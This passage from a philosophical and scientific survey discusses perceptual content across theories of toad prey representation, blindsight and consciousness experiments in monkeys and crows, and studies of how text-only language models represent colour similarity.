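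One reply comes from Elliott Sober's discussion of a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). The toy sorts balls by letting them fall through holes, and only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If those balls all happen to be green, the toy has selected them for being small and not for being green, because a small red ball would also have passed and a larger green one would not. Two properties can therefore always occur together even though only one of them affects what is selected.

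Sober's reply rules out a property that makes no difference, such as the colour of the balls. But worms' nutritional value and their shape both made a difference to the toad's ancestors. Snapping at worms would not have helped the toads survive if worms had not been nutritious, and cells tuned to that shape would not have helped if worms had looked different. So selection depended on both properties, at different points in the sequence. Fodor seems right that selection alone doesn't determine which one the toad represents. Millikan and Neander each add a rule about which point fixes the content, and each needs to defend that rule on other grounds.

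Fodor's own account is based on which responses depend on which others, not on natural selection. Frogs snap at flies only because they snap at small dark moving things. If they stopped snapping at small dark moving things, they would stop snapping at flies, but if there were no flies, they could still snap at pellets. Fodor concludes that the frog's state represents small dark moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error. We can discover such dependences partly through experiments, including experiments on nerve cells, without knowing how frogs evolved.

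### Does the toad's state have one definite content?

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that it is a mistake to search for a single correct answer. On his view, treating a toad as having beliefs and desires is a strategy for predicting what it will do, and the toad has them to the extent that the strategy works. If "it sees food" and "it sees a small moving thing" predict its behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which is true.

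Dennett imagines zookeepers moving frogs to an enclosure without flies, where small food pellets fly past. The frogs catch the pellets and thrive. At first we might say that a frog mistakes each pellet for a fly. After many generations it would be odd to call every successful meal a mistake, but nothing in the frogs' eyes or brains need have changed. Dennett sees no reason to expect a precise moment when the content changed.

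Dennett's view fits the way people choose descriptions of toads. In a garden, "it's looking for food" predicts well enough that a toad will pursue woodlice and caterpillars. In Ewert's laboratory it predicts badly, because the toad also hunts cardboard, and a description of the object's length and movement predicts much better. Dennett therefore has a reason to describe the target as a moving shape when predicting laboratory results, but someone interested in how the toad gets enough to eat could reasonably describe it as food.

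Donald Davidson denied that animals without language have thoughts. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believed the cat had gone up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which happens to be the oak. Nothing the dog does seems to favour one description over the other. He argues that a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, and that a creature without language does not behave in complex enough ways to justify attributing those beliefs to it.

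Davidson also argues that a believer must understand that its beliefs can be false, and that this understanding depends on communicating with others. John Searle replies in *Animal Minds* (1994) that a dog can correct a mistake without thinking about its own beliefs or having the concept of a belief. If a dog barking up an oak sees the cat in a maple, it runs to the maple.

Davidson's argument about descriptions shows only that English sentences may draw distinctions that the dog doesn't draw. Those sentences could still roughly translate something the dog thinks. Bees may represent colours without sharing our colour words, and the toad's content could likewise be coarser than "worm" or "food". Davidson was also writing about beliefs and other thoughts. Burge, who treats constancy as the mark of perception, holds that a perceptual state can be accurate or inaccurate without the network of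 beliefs that Davidson requires. But Davidson's doubts about error apply more to toads than to dogs, because the dog changes what it does when it sees the cat elsewhere, while Ewert's toads go on snapping behind a white stripe.

### What behaviour leaves open

The experiments make it unlikely that the toad represents its prey as a worm or as a pattern on the retina. Whether it represents the prey as food or as a moving shape depends on the theory of content, and most of the theories require evidence that the toad's snapping can't provide.

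| Account | What the toad represents | Is a healthy toad wrong about lengthwise cardboard? | What matters besides its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food | Yes | What made snapping succeed for its ancestors |
| Neander | A small elongated thing moving lengthwise | No | What its visual cells evolved to respond to |
| Dretske | The moving shape, or food if it can learn new signs of food | Depends on which | What information the state carried during learning or selection |
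| Fodor | A small moving thing | No | Which of its responses depend on which others |
| Dennett | Whatever best predicts what it does | Depends on the purpose of the prediction | No further fact |
| Davidson | It has no thoughts about prey | Neither right nor wrong in thought | Language |

Two toads could therefore pass and fail the same tests and still differ in content. Suppose one descends from toads that ate worms, and the other from toads that pursued the same moving shapes because doing so led them away from predators. Millikan would say that only the first represents food. Dennett would have no reason to distinguish them if they behaved the same way, and recordings from their brains might show no difference either.

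## Monkeys and crows: responding to a stimulus and reporting it

Ewert's toads could respond to a stripe they took for prey only by hunting it. A person can reach for a moving stripe and can also say whether anything was there. These two responses nearly always agree, but they can disagree after some kinds of brain damage, so we can't assume they are signs of a single state. Experimenters have drawn on those cases to design tests in which monkeys and crows give something like a report.

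### People who point at what they can't see

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. People who lose V1 on one side of the brain may have blindsight in the opposite half of their visual field, meaning they can point to a light there while saying that they see nothing. *A little history goes a long way* describes how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz recorded both the response and the report on every trial. The patient first made a forced choice about the stimulus, which measured discrimination, then pressed a "commentary key" to report whether he or she had seen it.

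A "yes" can mean that a subject saw a light, or only that they felt something happen. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, note that some patients have this feeling when a stimulus is conspicuous, but can't describe any shape or colour.

Cerebral achromatopsia is a loss of colour vision caused by damage to the cortex beyond V1, while the receptors in the eye still work. Charles Heywood, Alan Cowey and Freda Newcombe studied a patient, M.S., who said that everything looked grey and who could not name or sort colours. Yet he could find the border between two adjoining patches that matched in brightness and differed only in wavelength. An experimenter who ran only that test would have credited him with colour vision. His visual system evidently represented where the border was, but it either did not represent which colour lay on each side or did not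 do so in a form he could use to name or sort colours. So a report can reveal a limit on content that a discrimination test misses, whatever it reveals about experience.

### Monkeys that signal "nothing there"

Monkeys without V1 also respond to things they might not see. Nicholas Humphrey studied a monkey called Helen who had lost V1 on both sides. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) quotes Humphrey as writing that anyone who watched her move around would have assumed her vision was almost back to normal. Helen's movements could not show whether she had blindsight, because they were responses to stimuli and not reports of seeing them.

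In *Blindsight in monkeys* (1995), Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig compared three monkeys that had lost V1 on one side with an intact monkey. In the first task, the monkey touched the centre of a screen to start a trial, and a light flashed briefly in one of the four corners. The monkey earned a reward for touching that corner. According to Allen-Hermanson, the injured monkeys were right more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the flash fell in the affected half of their visual field.

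The second task included trials without a flash. The correct response on those trials was to touch a large white square, which stayed on the screen in the intact half of the monkey's visual field. The injured monkeys touched the square when no light appeared, but they also touched it when a light flashed on the affected side. Yoshida and Isa describe correct responses to those flashes as "virtually absent". The monkeys lost a reward each time, since touching the light's location would still have earned one.

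Touching the white square can be right or wrong about what was there, unlike a bee's landing on a card. Under the rules of Cowey and Stoerig's task, touching the square is right if there was no light and wrong if there was one. But the experimenters chose those rules, and the monkeys may have learned others. For example, a monkey could have learned to touch a flash on the intact side and to touch the square otherwise. That rule would have worked well in the earliest experiments, where most flashes were on the intact side.

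In a follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), Cowey and Stoerig showed the monkeys some lights in pairs. When one light of a pair fell on the affected side, two of the three monkeys consistently ignored it and responded as if only the other had appeared.

### Weak vision and a cautious monkey

Perhaps the monkeys did see the flashes, but only faintly. Campion, Latto and Smith (1983), in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?*, had already raised this possibility for human patients. A monkey that sees a flash faintly can score well when it has to pick a location and still choose "nothing there" when that is an option.

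Signal detection theory shows how. Suppose each location gives the monkey evidence for a light, and the amount varies randomly from trial to trial. The evidence averages 0 without a light and $d'$ with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the monkey must choose which of two locations has the light, it picks the one with more evidence and is right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If it must say whether there was a light at one location, it needs a criterion $c$, and says "yes" only when the evidence exceeds $c$. It then detects a light with probability $\Phi(d' - c)$ and gives a false alarm with probability $\Phi(-c)$.

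With $d' = 1.8$, the monkey picks the right location 90 per cent of the time. It reports 82 per cent of lights if its criterion is 0.9, but only 12 per cent if its criterion is 3, although its vision is the same in both cases. A monkey used to bright flashes on its intact side might well set such a strict criterion and treat anything fainter as no light.

Cowey and Stoerig could not rule this out. Yoshida and Isa add that the white square was on the screen only in the second task, which the monkeys did several months after the first. They therefore designed an experiment that used the same stimuli in both tasks and ran both in the same session.

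The researchers trained two macaques, T and A, and then removed V1 on the left side. In the forced-choice task, a spot of light appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, some trials had no spot, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still on those trials. After the surgery, the researchers reintroduced the yes-no task only on the intact side before testing the affected side. They also tested the monkeys on the same tasks with very faint spots on the intact side, to see how the monkeys performed when their vision was weak but otherwise normal.

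If a monkey sees the spot in a fraction $s$ of trials and guesses in the rest, its score in the forced-choice task should be $P = s + (1 - s)/2$. It should therefore detect a fraction $s = 2P - 1$ of the spots in the yes-no task.

| Spot | Monkey | Forced choice: correct | Yes-no: predicted | Yes-no: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected side | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Affected side | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
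| Intact side, faint | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Intact side, faint | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Both monkeys did about as well as predicted with faint spots on the intact side, but missed far more spots than predicted on the affected side. To separate sensitivity from caution, Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a spot appeared. The monkeys were readier to look when spots were common, which made it possible to measure detections and false alarms under many different criteria. Sensitivity on the affected side was still lower in the yes-no task than in the forced-choice task, with no such difference for faint spots on the intact side.

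On the affected side, the monkeys also leaned towards "yes", although this bias was statistically clear only in monkey T. A strict criterion for "yes" would have produced the opposite bias, so it can't explain their misses. Scattered light can't explain their successes either, because neither monkey could find a spot that fell on the natural blind spot of its intact side.

This is good evidence against ordinary weak vision, though it comes from only two animals. It does not show that the monkeys were blind to the spots, because they still detected about half of them in the yes-no task. Yoshida and Isa can't tell whether these were correct guesses or whether the monkeys felt that something was happening, as some patients do. Hampton (2021), in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, points out that, with suitable displays, monkeys and people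 without V1 damage also show a gap between detecting and locating a stimulus.

The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly suggested another explanation for Cowey and Stoerig's results, which is that the second task gives a monkey more to remember, and this might narrow its attention so that it misses flashes it would have noticed in the first. Allen-Hermanson replies that the injured monkeys could not recognise fruit or model snakes on the affected side, even when they seemed to be attending to it. In Yoshida and Isa's experiment, the yes-no task demanded just as much memory when the spots were faint, yet the monkeys performed as predicted, which also counts against Mole and Kelly's explanation. Attention might still be poor on the affected side alone.

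Allen-Hermanson would prefer two conflicting responses to one stimulus, as Weiskrantz obtained with his commentary keys. He proposes training a monkey to touch a green square when an X or an O appears and a red square when nothing does. Each square would have a part marked X and a part marked O, and the monkey would have to touch the part of the green square that matched the letter. If V1 damage then led it to touch the X on the red square after an X appeared, it would be signalling "nothing" and identifying the letter with the same touch.

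Reaction times provide a simpler version of this test. Cowey and Alexander (2012), in *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events in the blind field?*, used Cowey and Stoerig's original procedure with conspicuous striped targets. The monkeys almost always classed targets on the affected side as blanks, but they did so more slowly than on trials that really were blank. So something in the monkeys registered the target even when they signalled that there was none.

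### A flash that makes monkeys do worse than chance

Experimenters can also compare visible stimuli with barely visible ones in animals without brain damage. But a briefer flash is a weaker stimulus, so it should have weaker effects whether or not the animal perceives it differently. Opposite effects are harder to explain by stimulus strength alone. Crump and Birch (2022) give a human example in *Animal Consciousness*, a critical article on such experiments. Experimenters show people the word "SPICE" and then ask them to complete "SPI..." with any other word. People usually avoid "SPICE" if they saw it clearly, but tend to write it if it appeared too briefly for them to notice.

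*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that needs no words. A reward was in one of two treasure chests on a screen, and a star always appeared on the side of the other chest. When people could see the star, they quickly learned to choose the chest opposite it. When the star lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds and another image then masked it, they reported not seeing it and chose correctly less than half the time. Rhesus monkeys also learned to use the visible star, but with the brief, masked one they chose correctly in only 43.5 per cent of trials and did not improve over hundreds of attempts.

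A score of 43.5 per cent means that something pulled the monkey towards the brief star. If the brief star were just a weaker version of the long one, and the monkey could use it in a fraction $p$ of trials and guessed in the rest, it would be right in $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2}$ of them, which can't fall below 50 per cent. If the star instead drew the monkey's choice in a fraction $k$ of trials and it guessed in the rest, it would be right in $(1 - k)/2$, so $k$ would be 13 per cent. A weaker effect could have come from a single process working less well, but this result needs at least two processes.

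It is less clear that one of the processes is conscious. Hampton objects that Ben-Haim and colleagues varied only the duration of the cue and measured its effect on one kind of task. A weak flash might be enough to attract a monkey's attention, while the monkey might need a stronger signal to learn a rule and override that attraction. The effect would then reverse as the signal grew stronger, even if neither process were conscious.

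Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to rule this out in people. Crump and Birch report that when the researchers told some participants about the brief cues partway through, many began to see them and did nearly as well as with long cues, although the signal was no stronger. The researchers could not tell the monkeys about the cues, so their argument assumes that an explanation that fails for people also fails for macaques. This assumption is reasonable for such a close relative, but it would be much weaker for a crow or a bee. Also, only the people reported on the star, and the researchers used those reports to interpret the monkeys' choices.

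### Crows that have to wait for the rule

Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, did train animals to report a stimulus. A grey square flashed on a screen in half of the trials, and the screen stayed blank in the others. After 2.5 seconds, a red or blue square told the crow how to give its answer:

| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
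| Grey square appeared | Move the head | Keep still |
| No grey square | Keep still | Move the head |

Crump and Birch describe how the two crows learned the task with easily visible squares and got almost every trial right. The researchers then made some squares so faint that only about half the time the crows responded as if they had seen them. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 480 nerve cells in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a part of the bird's brain that functions much like the prefrontal cortex in mammals.

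Early activity mostly followed the intensity of the square and, according to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, peaked about 225 milliseconds after the square appeared. From about 380 to 1,000 milliseconds, other cells fired differently depending on what the crow would later report. Two equally faint squares could produce different activity if the crow reported only one of them. Some cells also responded when there was no square but the crow reported one. These false alarms are relevant to perceptual content because they look like cases in which the crow represented a square that was not there.

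In Nieder's task, the crow could not know during the delay whether it would have to move, because the colour that told it how to answer appeared only afterwards. To report "yes", it had to move after red and stay still after blue. If the crow had always moved its head to report a square, the late activity could have been preparation for that movement. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, concludes that some of the cells signalled the upcoming choice rather than the physical stimulus or the intended action.

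The delay does not rule out every kind of preparation. A crow that had seen the square could have formed the plan "move on red, keep still on blue", and one that had not could have formed the reverse. The late activity might represent that plan rather than the square. Crump and Birch list planning, working memory and registering the square as unexpected among the processes that could explain it. Experimenters could change the rule from block to block, so that the same square required different plans, and check whether the cells' activity tracked the square or the plan.

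### When a response counts as a report

Labelling a button "yes" is not enough to make pressing it a report. The crow experiment and Yoshida and Isa's experiment suggest three conditions that a response should meet to count as a report.

The animal should learn the response on clear cases, where the experimenter knows what it could see and can check that it uses one response for "present" and the other for "absent". The crows responded almost perfectly on clear cases before they were shown a faint square. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys had mastered the yes-no task before they lost V1, so they are unlikely to have learned a special rule for the affected side.

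The experimenter should then test the animal on faint stimuli. When every stimulus is obvious, the response follows the stimulus exactly, so a report can't be distinguished from a reaction to light. If the same faint square sometimes leads to "yes" and sometimes to "no", the response must depend on something that varies inside the animal.

The response should also agree or disagree systematically with a state that the experimenter measures independently. Otherwise, a "no" might reflect a lapse of attention or a habit of keeping still. Experimenters measured the crows' nerve cell activity before the answer, and how well the monkeys located the same lights or how long they took to call them blanks. A language model's statement that it sees something would need a similar independent check.

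Sceptics reply that a response can meet all these conditions and still not report an experience. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, argues that the crows made a perceptual decision, choosing between answers on uncertain evidence, and that an animal could do this without feeling anything. In his view, comparing animals with people doesn't help, because the question is whether an animal that responds like a person also feels like one. The amount of training is another reason for doubt, since Nieder told Crump and Birch that one crow needed 26,000 trials and the other 41,000. People can respond to stimuli they don't consciously see, even holding back a movement after a hidden stop signal, so a heavily trained crow might do something similar.

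Gutfreund's objection is strong against claims about experience but much weaker against claims about content, because he accepts that the crow's cells carry an internal representation that the crow uses to control its behaviour. A crow without any experience could still mistakenly represent a square as present.

Crump and Birch would be more impressed if an animal could give its reports in new ways without training for each one. They cite an experiment by Solvi and colleagues in which bumblebees learned to approach either a cube or a sphere that they could see but not touch. In the dark, where they could touch the shapes but not see them, the bees spent more time on the shape that had brought a reward.

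## Text-only language models: colour similarity without sight

A language model that has never processed an image can still answer questions about colour in plain English, whereas Nieder's crows needed tens of thousands of trials to learn how to report a grey square. If asked whether orange is more like red or blue, the model will choose red. In animals, judgements of likeness are evidence of colour appearance, the highest of Kelber and Osorio's four grades. But a text-only model receives no light, so if its judgements match people's, the pattern must come from the text it learned from or from the question itself.

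### Comparing two sets of similarities

To compare a model with people, experimenters collect a judgement for every pair in a set of colours, or $n(n-1)/2$ judgements for $n$ colours. They arrange the judgements in two matrices, one for people and one for the model, each with a row and a column for every colour. The table shows an invented example with three colours, and so three pairs. People and two models, P and Q, rate how different the colours in each pair are, from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different).

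| Pair | People | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Orange and blue | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The usual comparison is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both matrices put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Model P's correlation with people is 1, although two of its ratings differ from theirs. Model Q reverses the order of the last two pairs. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $m$ is the number of pairs, its correlation is

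$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5.$$

This calculation assumes that the model's "red" corresponds to people's red. Unsupervised alignment ignores the names and matches the colours using only the ratings. The model's three colours can be paired with people's in six ways, and the method selects the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between ratings. For model P, the correct pairing has the smallest total, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. For model Q, the correct pairing gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, but swapping red and orange gives only 2. The method therefore pairs Q's red with people's orange and matches only blue correctly, a matching rate of one in three.

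Model Q gets the broad grouping right, with red and orange together and blue apart, but gets the details wrong. In a large set of colours, most pairs contain colours from different groups, so the similarities from a model like Q could correlate highly with people's and still fail the alignment.

### Colour words in early models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used correlation to study three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the lists of numbers that the models compute for colour words, rather than asking the models for ratings. The human data came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They placed each word at the average position of its chips in the CIELAB colour space. CIELAB has axes from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow, and distance in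 it roughly corresponds to how different two colours look.

Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common colour words and put each into the same 366 sentences, so that differences in context could not affect the result. Similarities in the best layer of BERT had a Kendall correlation of 0.24 with those in the colour space, so any two similarities were ranked in the same order about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Shuffling the colours removed the effect, so the correlation was probably not due to chance.

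Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, reached 0.23. Statistics on which words occur within three places of each colour word reached 0.17. BERT had a clearer lead in a second test, which involved predicting a chip's position in the colour space from the words people used for it, but the simpler methods still came close. Writers use "red" and "orange" for many of the same things, such as sunsets and flames, and a table of word counts can pick up this overlap without any perception of colour.

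Abdou and colleagues also found that colour words often used in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", fitted the colour space less well. We should expect this if the pattern comes from descriptions of coloured things, because "Red Army" doesn't describe the army's appearance.

### Ninety-three colours

Later models can give ratings directly. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to compare colours, sounds and tastes, and recovered the colour wheel from the answers. They describe the result as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains.

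*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) increased the number of colours from 23 to 93, giving 4,278 pairs. It used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who all looked at coloured patches. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received each colour as a hexadecimal code, such as #FF0000 for red, and rated the pairs on the same scale from 0 to 7.

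No computer can try every way of pairing 93 colours with 93 others. Kawakita and colleagues instead searched for a set of weights $\Gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the difference between colours $i$ and $j$ in one matrix, $D'_{kl}$ is the difference between $k$ and $l$ in the other, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight given to the idea that $i$ and $k$ are the same colour. A colour counts as matched if its largest weight is on the same colour in the other matrix. Such a search can settle on a poor solution, so they ran it 500 times and kept the best result.

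They also tested two formulas for the difference between colours. One uses the distance between the colours' red, green and blue (RGB) values, and the other a standard difference measure in CIELAB.

| Compared with typical viewers | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
| CIELAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% (4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% (11) |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% (5) |
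| Red-green colour-blind viewers | 0.57 | 7.5% (7) |
| Chance | about 0 | 1.1% (1) |

GPT-4 and the CIELAB formula have similar correlations but very different matching rates. GPT-4's result is remarkable, but it doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone, because OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on images. GPT-3.5 learned only from text, and the method correctly matched 11 of its colours. In many of the errors, the method matched a colour with a similar one.

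The matching rate measures agreement with typical viewers, which a system can reach without seeing the colours. GPT-4, which was given strings of characters instead of patches in this test, matched typical viewers on 85 colours, while the colour-blind participants, who saw every patch, matched them on only seven. If the rate measured how well a system perceives colour, GPT-4 would perceive it far better than colour-blind people do.

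### What the digits give away

A hexadecimal code contains three two-digit numbers, which state how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit, on a scale from 0 to 255. Red is #FF0000, or (255, 0, 0). Orange is #FFA500, or (255, 165, 0), and blue is #0000FF, or (0, 0, 255). The distance between red and orange is therefore 165. Between red and blue it is

$$\sqrt{255^2 + 255^2} \approx 361,$$

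and between orange and blue it is about 397. This is the order in which people rank the pairs in the invented example. A short program could produce it without any information about how colours look or what people write about them.

The digits are a confound, like brightness in the seal experiments, because they allow correct answers without the ability the test is meant to reveal. They also contain information about human vision, because engineers chose the three primaries to suit human eyes. This helps explain why a formula as crude as RGB distance correlates at 0.60 with people's judgements.

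Kawakita and colleagues included the RGB and CIELAB formulas to check whether the GPT models were only calculating their ratings from the digits. Neither formula matched more than five colours, so they conclude that the ratings do not simply reflect either one. That is fair, but a model could calculate similarity from the digits in some other way. People's ratings probably level off once two colours look entirely different, while RGB distance keeps growing. A rank correlation ignores this mismatch, but the alignment method compares the sizes of the differences. A formula that flattened the largest distances might therefore match many more colours, and it would still be only a calculation from the digits.

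A model may also have learned what colour codes mean from how people use them. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that web pages contain colour codes close to ordinary prose. They asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly it associated each of 71 codes with each of 70 concepts, including "lemon" and "justice". GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. The ratings of two random halves of the human participants had a correlation of 0.93. The digits of a code don't contain information about how strongly people associate a shade with justice, so GPT-4 had learned such associations from other data, which may have included images.

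Only studies that use colour words instead of codes exclude the confound completely. Abdou and colleagues' study and two by Loyola and colleagues do this.

### Colour names from "dark green" to "funeral roses"

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours with names that internet users invented. The names were much more varied than the single words Abdou and colleagues used. The models' representations of these names fitted the colour space poorly, and the fit got worse as the names became more subjective.

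The same models did surprisingly well at comparing the names. Given a pair such as "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper", they had to fill in the missing word in a sentence saying that one was darker, lighter or deeper than the other. They often ranked the correct word first out of 81, even for highly subjective names. So a model may contain usable information about how two colours are related without arranging all its colours the way human vision does. But this information could also come from text, since descriptions of rotten meat usually suggest a darker colour than descriptions of fresh peppers do.

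*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examines how colour information changes across a model's layers. The researchers tested five text-only models from 2023 and 2024 and one that also takes images, using two collections of colour names, one with 8,521 names in ten languages and the other with 21,364 in six. At every layer, they measured how closely the similarities between the model's representations followed distances in CIELAB. The measure is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

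On both collections, alignment peaked at only about 0.2, between layers 0 and 6, and had fallen by about 80 per cent by the last layer. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the later layers discard resemblances between colours because their job is to predict the next word, which seldom depends on such resemblances. The size of the fall depends on the sample. On a standard set of 122 colour chips, alignment persisted through more layers. When the researchers used only 122 of the English names at a time, the fall ranged from about a third in one model to about two thirds in another.

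The early peak is weaker evidence than it seems. In three of the text-only models it is at layer 0, which contains the list of numbers that the software looks up for each token before the model does any computation. The researchers averaged these lists over all the tokens in a name. "Light blue" and "dark blue" share a word, so their averages would be similar even if each word's numbers were random. Names that contained a basic colour word had three to four times the peak alignment of those that did not, as expected if shared words contribute to the peak, but a model that had learned how the basic colours are related would show the same difference. Abdou and colleagues' 18 separate words avoid this problem.

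Loyola and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read colour information from each layer. The best classifier distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy, using layer 6 of the model Mistral. This shows that the layer contains information about which colours are warm or cool, but much of it could come from a list that marks "red" as warm and "blue" as cool. The evidence that better alignment leads to better classification is weak. Of the 120 correlations calculated, 12.5 per cent were statistically significant, and about 5 per cent would be expected to be significant by chance.

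CIELAB may also be the wrong standard for large differences. In Kawakita and colleagues' test, CIELAB matched only four of 93 colours with people's judgements. A model could therefore fit CIELAB badly and still organise colours roughly as people do. Even so, these results are far below the 85 matches GPT-4 achieved with codes. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

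### Rating what one has not sensed

Other researchers have asked models how people experience things through the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings of about 4,442 words from two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two models also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. The models rated words on qualities such as emotion or concreteness, and on how much people experience a thing through a particular sense or part of the body, for example how much they experience a flower by smelling it.

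Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agree with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement for the model in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the scales for bodily movement. GPT-4 produced all six of these results on the sensory and movement scales. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that correlations with people on the visual scale were 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

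Xu and colleagues found some evidence that training on images improved the models. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. But companies reveal little about how they train their models, so the researchers could not separate the effect of images from that of other changes.

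Later work makes the ratings harder to interpret. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that the visual ratings of GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, correlated at −0.08 with people's. After further training on human ratings, its correlations rose above 0.8 on 7 of 11 scales for the senses and bodily movement. The training improved its ratings of English words even when the examples were in Dutch. In contrast, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger models' ratings mostly follow human patterns without such training. However, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) finds a large gap between people and all 21 models tested on a different task, listing the properties of abstract concepts.

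Wu and colleagues trained the model further using only words and numbers, so it gained no new sense and processed no new images. Yet its ratings became much more like those of a being that sees, hears and touches. A good match on these scales is therefore weak evidence of perceptual content. A poor match is also weak evidence against it, because the scales concern people's experience in general, not anything in front of the model.

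### What blind people know about colour

People can know how colours are related without perceiving them. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, compared judgements about colour names with judgements about the colours themselves. People with red-green colour blindness arranged the names much as people with typical colour vision did, although they confused some of the colours when they saw them. People blind from birth can also give similarity judgements that resemble those of the sighted, and Abdou and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Saysani and colleagues as further evidence.

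Blind people know more about colour than which colours resemble each other. They also understand why objects have the colours they do, even when they don't know a particular object's colour. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. The groups also gave similar explanations and made similar judgements about objects they had never come across.

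A blind person who hears that a shirt is orange can work out that it is closer in colour to a tomato than to the sky. This belief is about colour and can be true or false, but the shirt does not look orange to that person, and swapping it for a blue one of the same cut and cloth would change nothing in their vision. People can therefore judge colour similarities correctly from knowledge gained through language, without any perceptual state that represents colour. The same pattern of judgements in a text-only model is not sufficient evidence of such a state.

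Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a text-only model, because they perceive the world through other senses and know what it is to perceive something. The model does neither, so any unfairness in the comparison favours the model.

A defender of perceptual content might reply that a colour is just its place among the other colours, so that red would be whatever is close to orange, further from blue, and so on through every pair. Kawakita and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since GPT-4's ratings were enough to identify 85 colours without their names. But knowing how all the colours are related is not enough to tell which colour a particular card is. A text-only model can place blue correctly among the other colours, but it must be told that the card is blue. Von Frisch's bees had to find that out from the light the card reflected, and they went to the blue card wherever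 he put it.

The evidence still supports the claim that text-only models represent some of the relations between colours, or at least between colour words. Studies that used words rather than digits support this, though the match with human vision is modest and word counts explain much of it. Models can use some of this information, as the comparisons between "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper" show. It is more like what a blind person knows about orange than what a bee sees when it looks at a coloured card.

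## Vision-language models: colour tests with real images

A text-only model has to be told that a card is blue, but a vision-language model can get this from a picture. Experimenters can change the card's colour, lighting or background and see whether the model's answer changes. These tests resemble those on bees and chicks, but the rival explanations are different.

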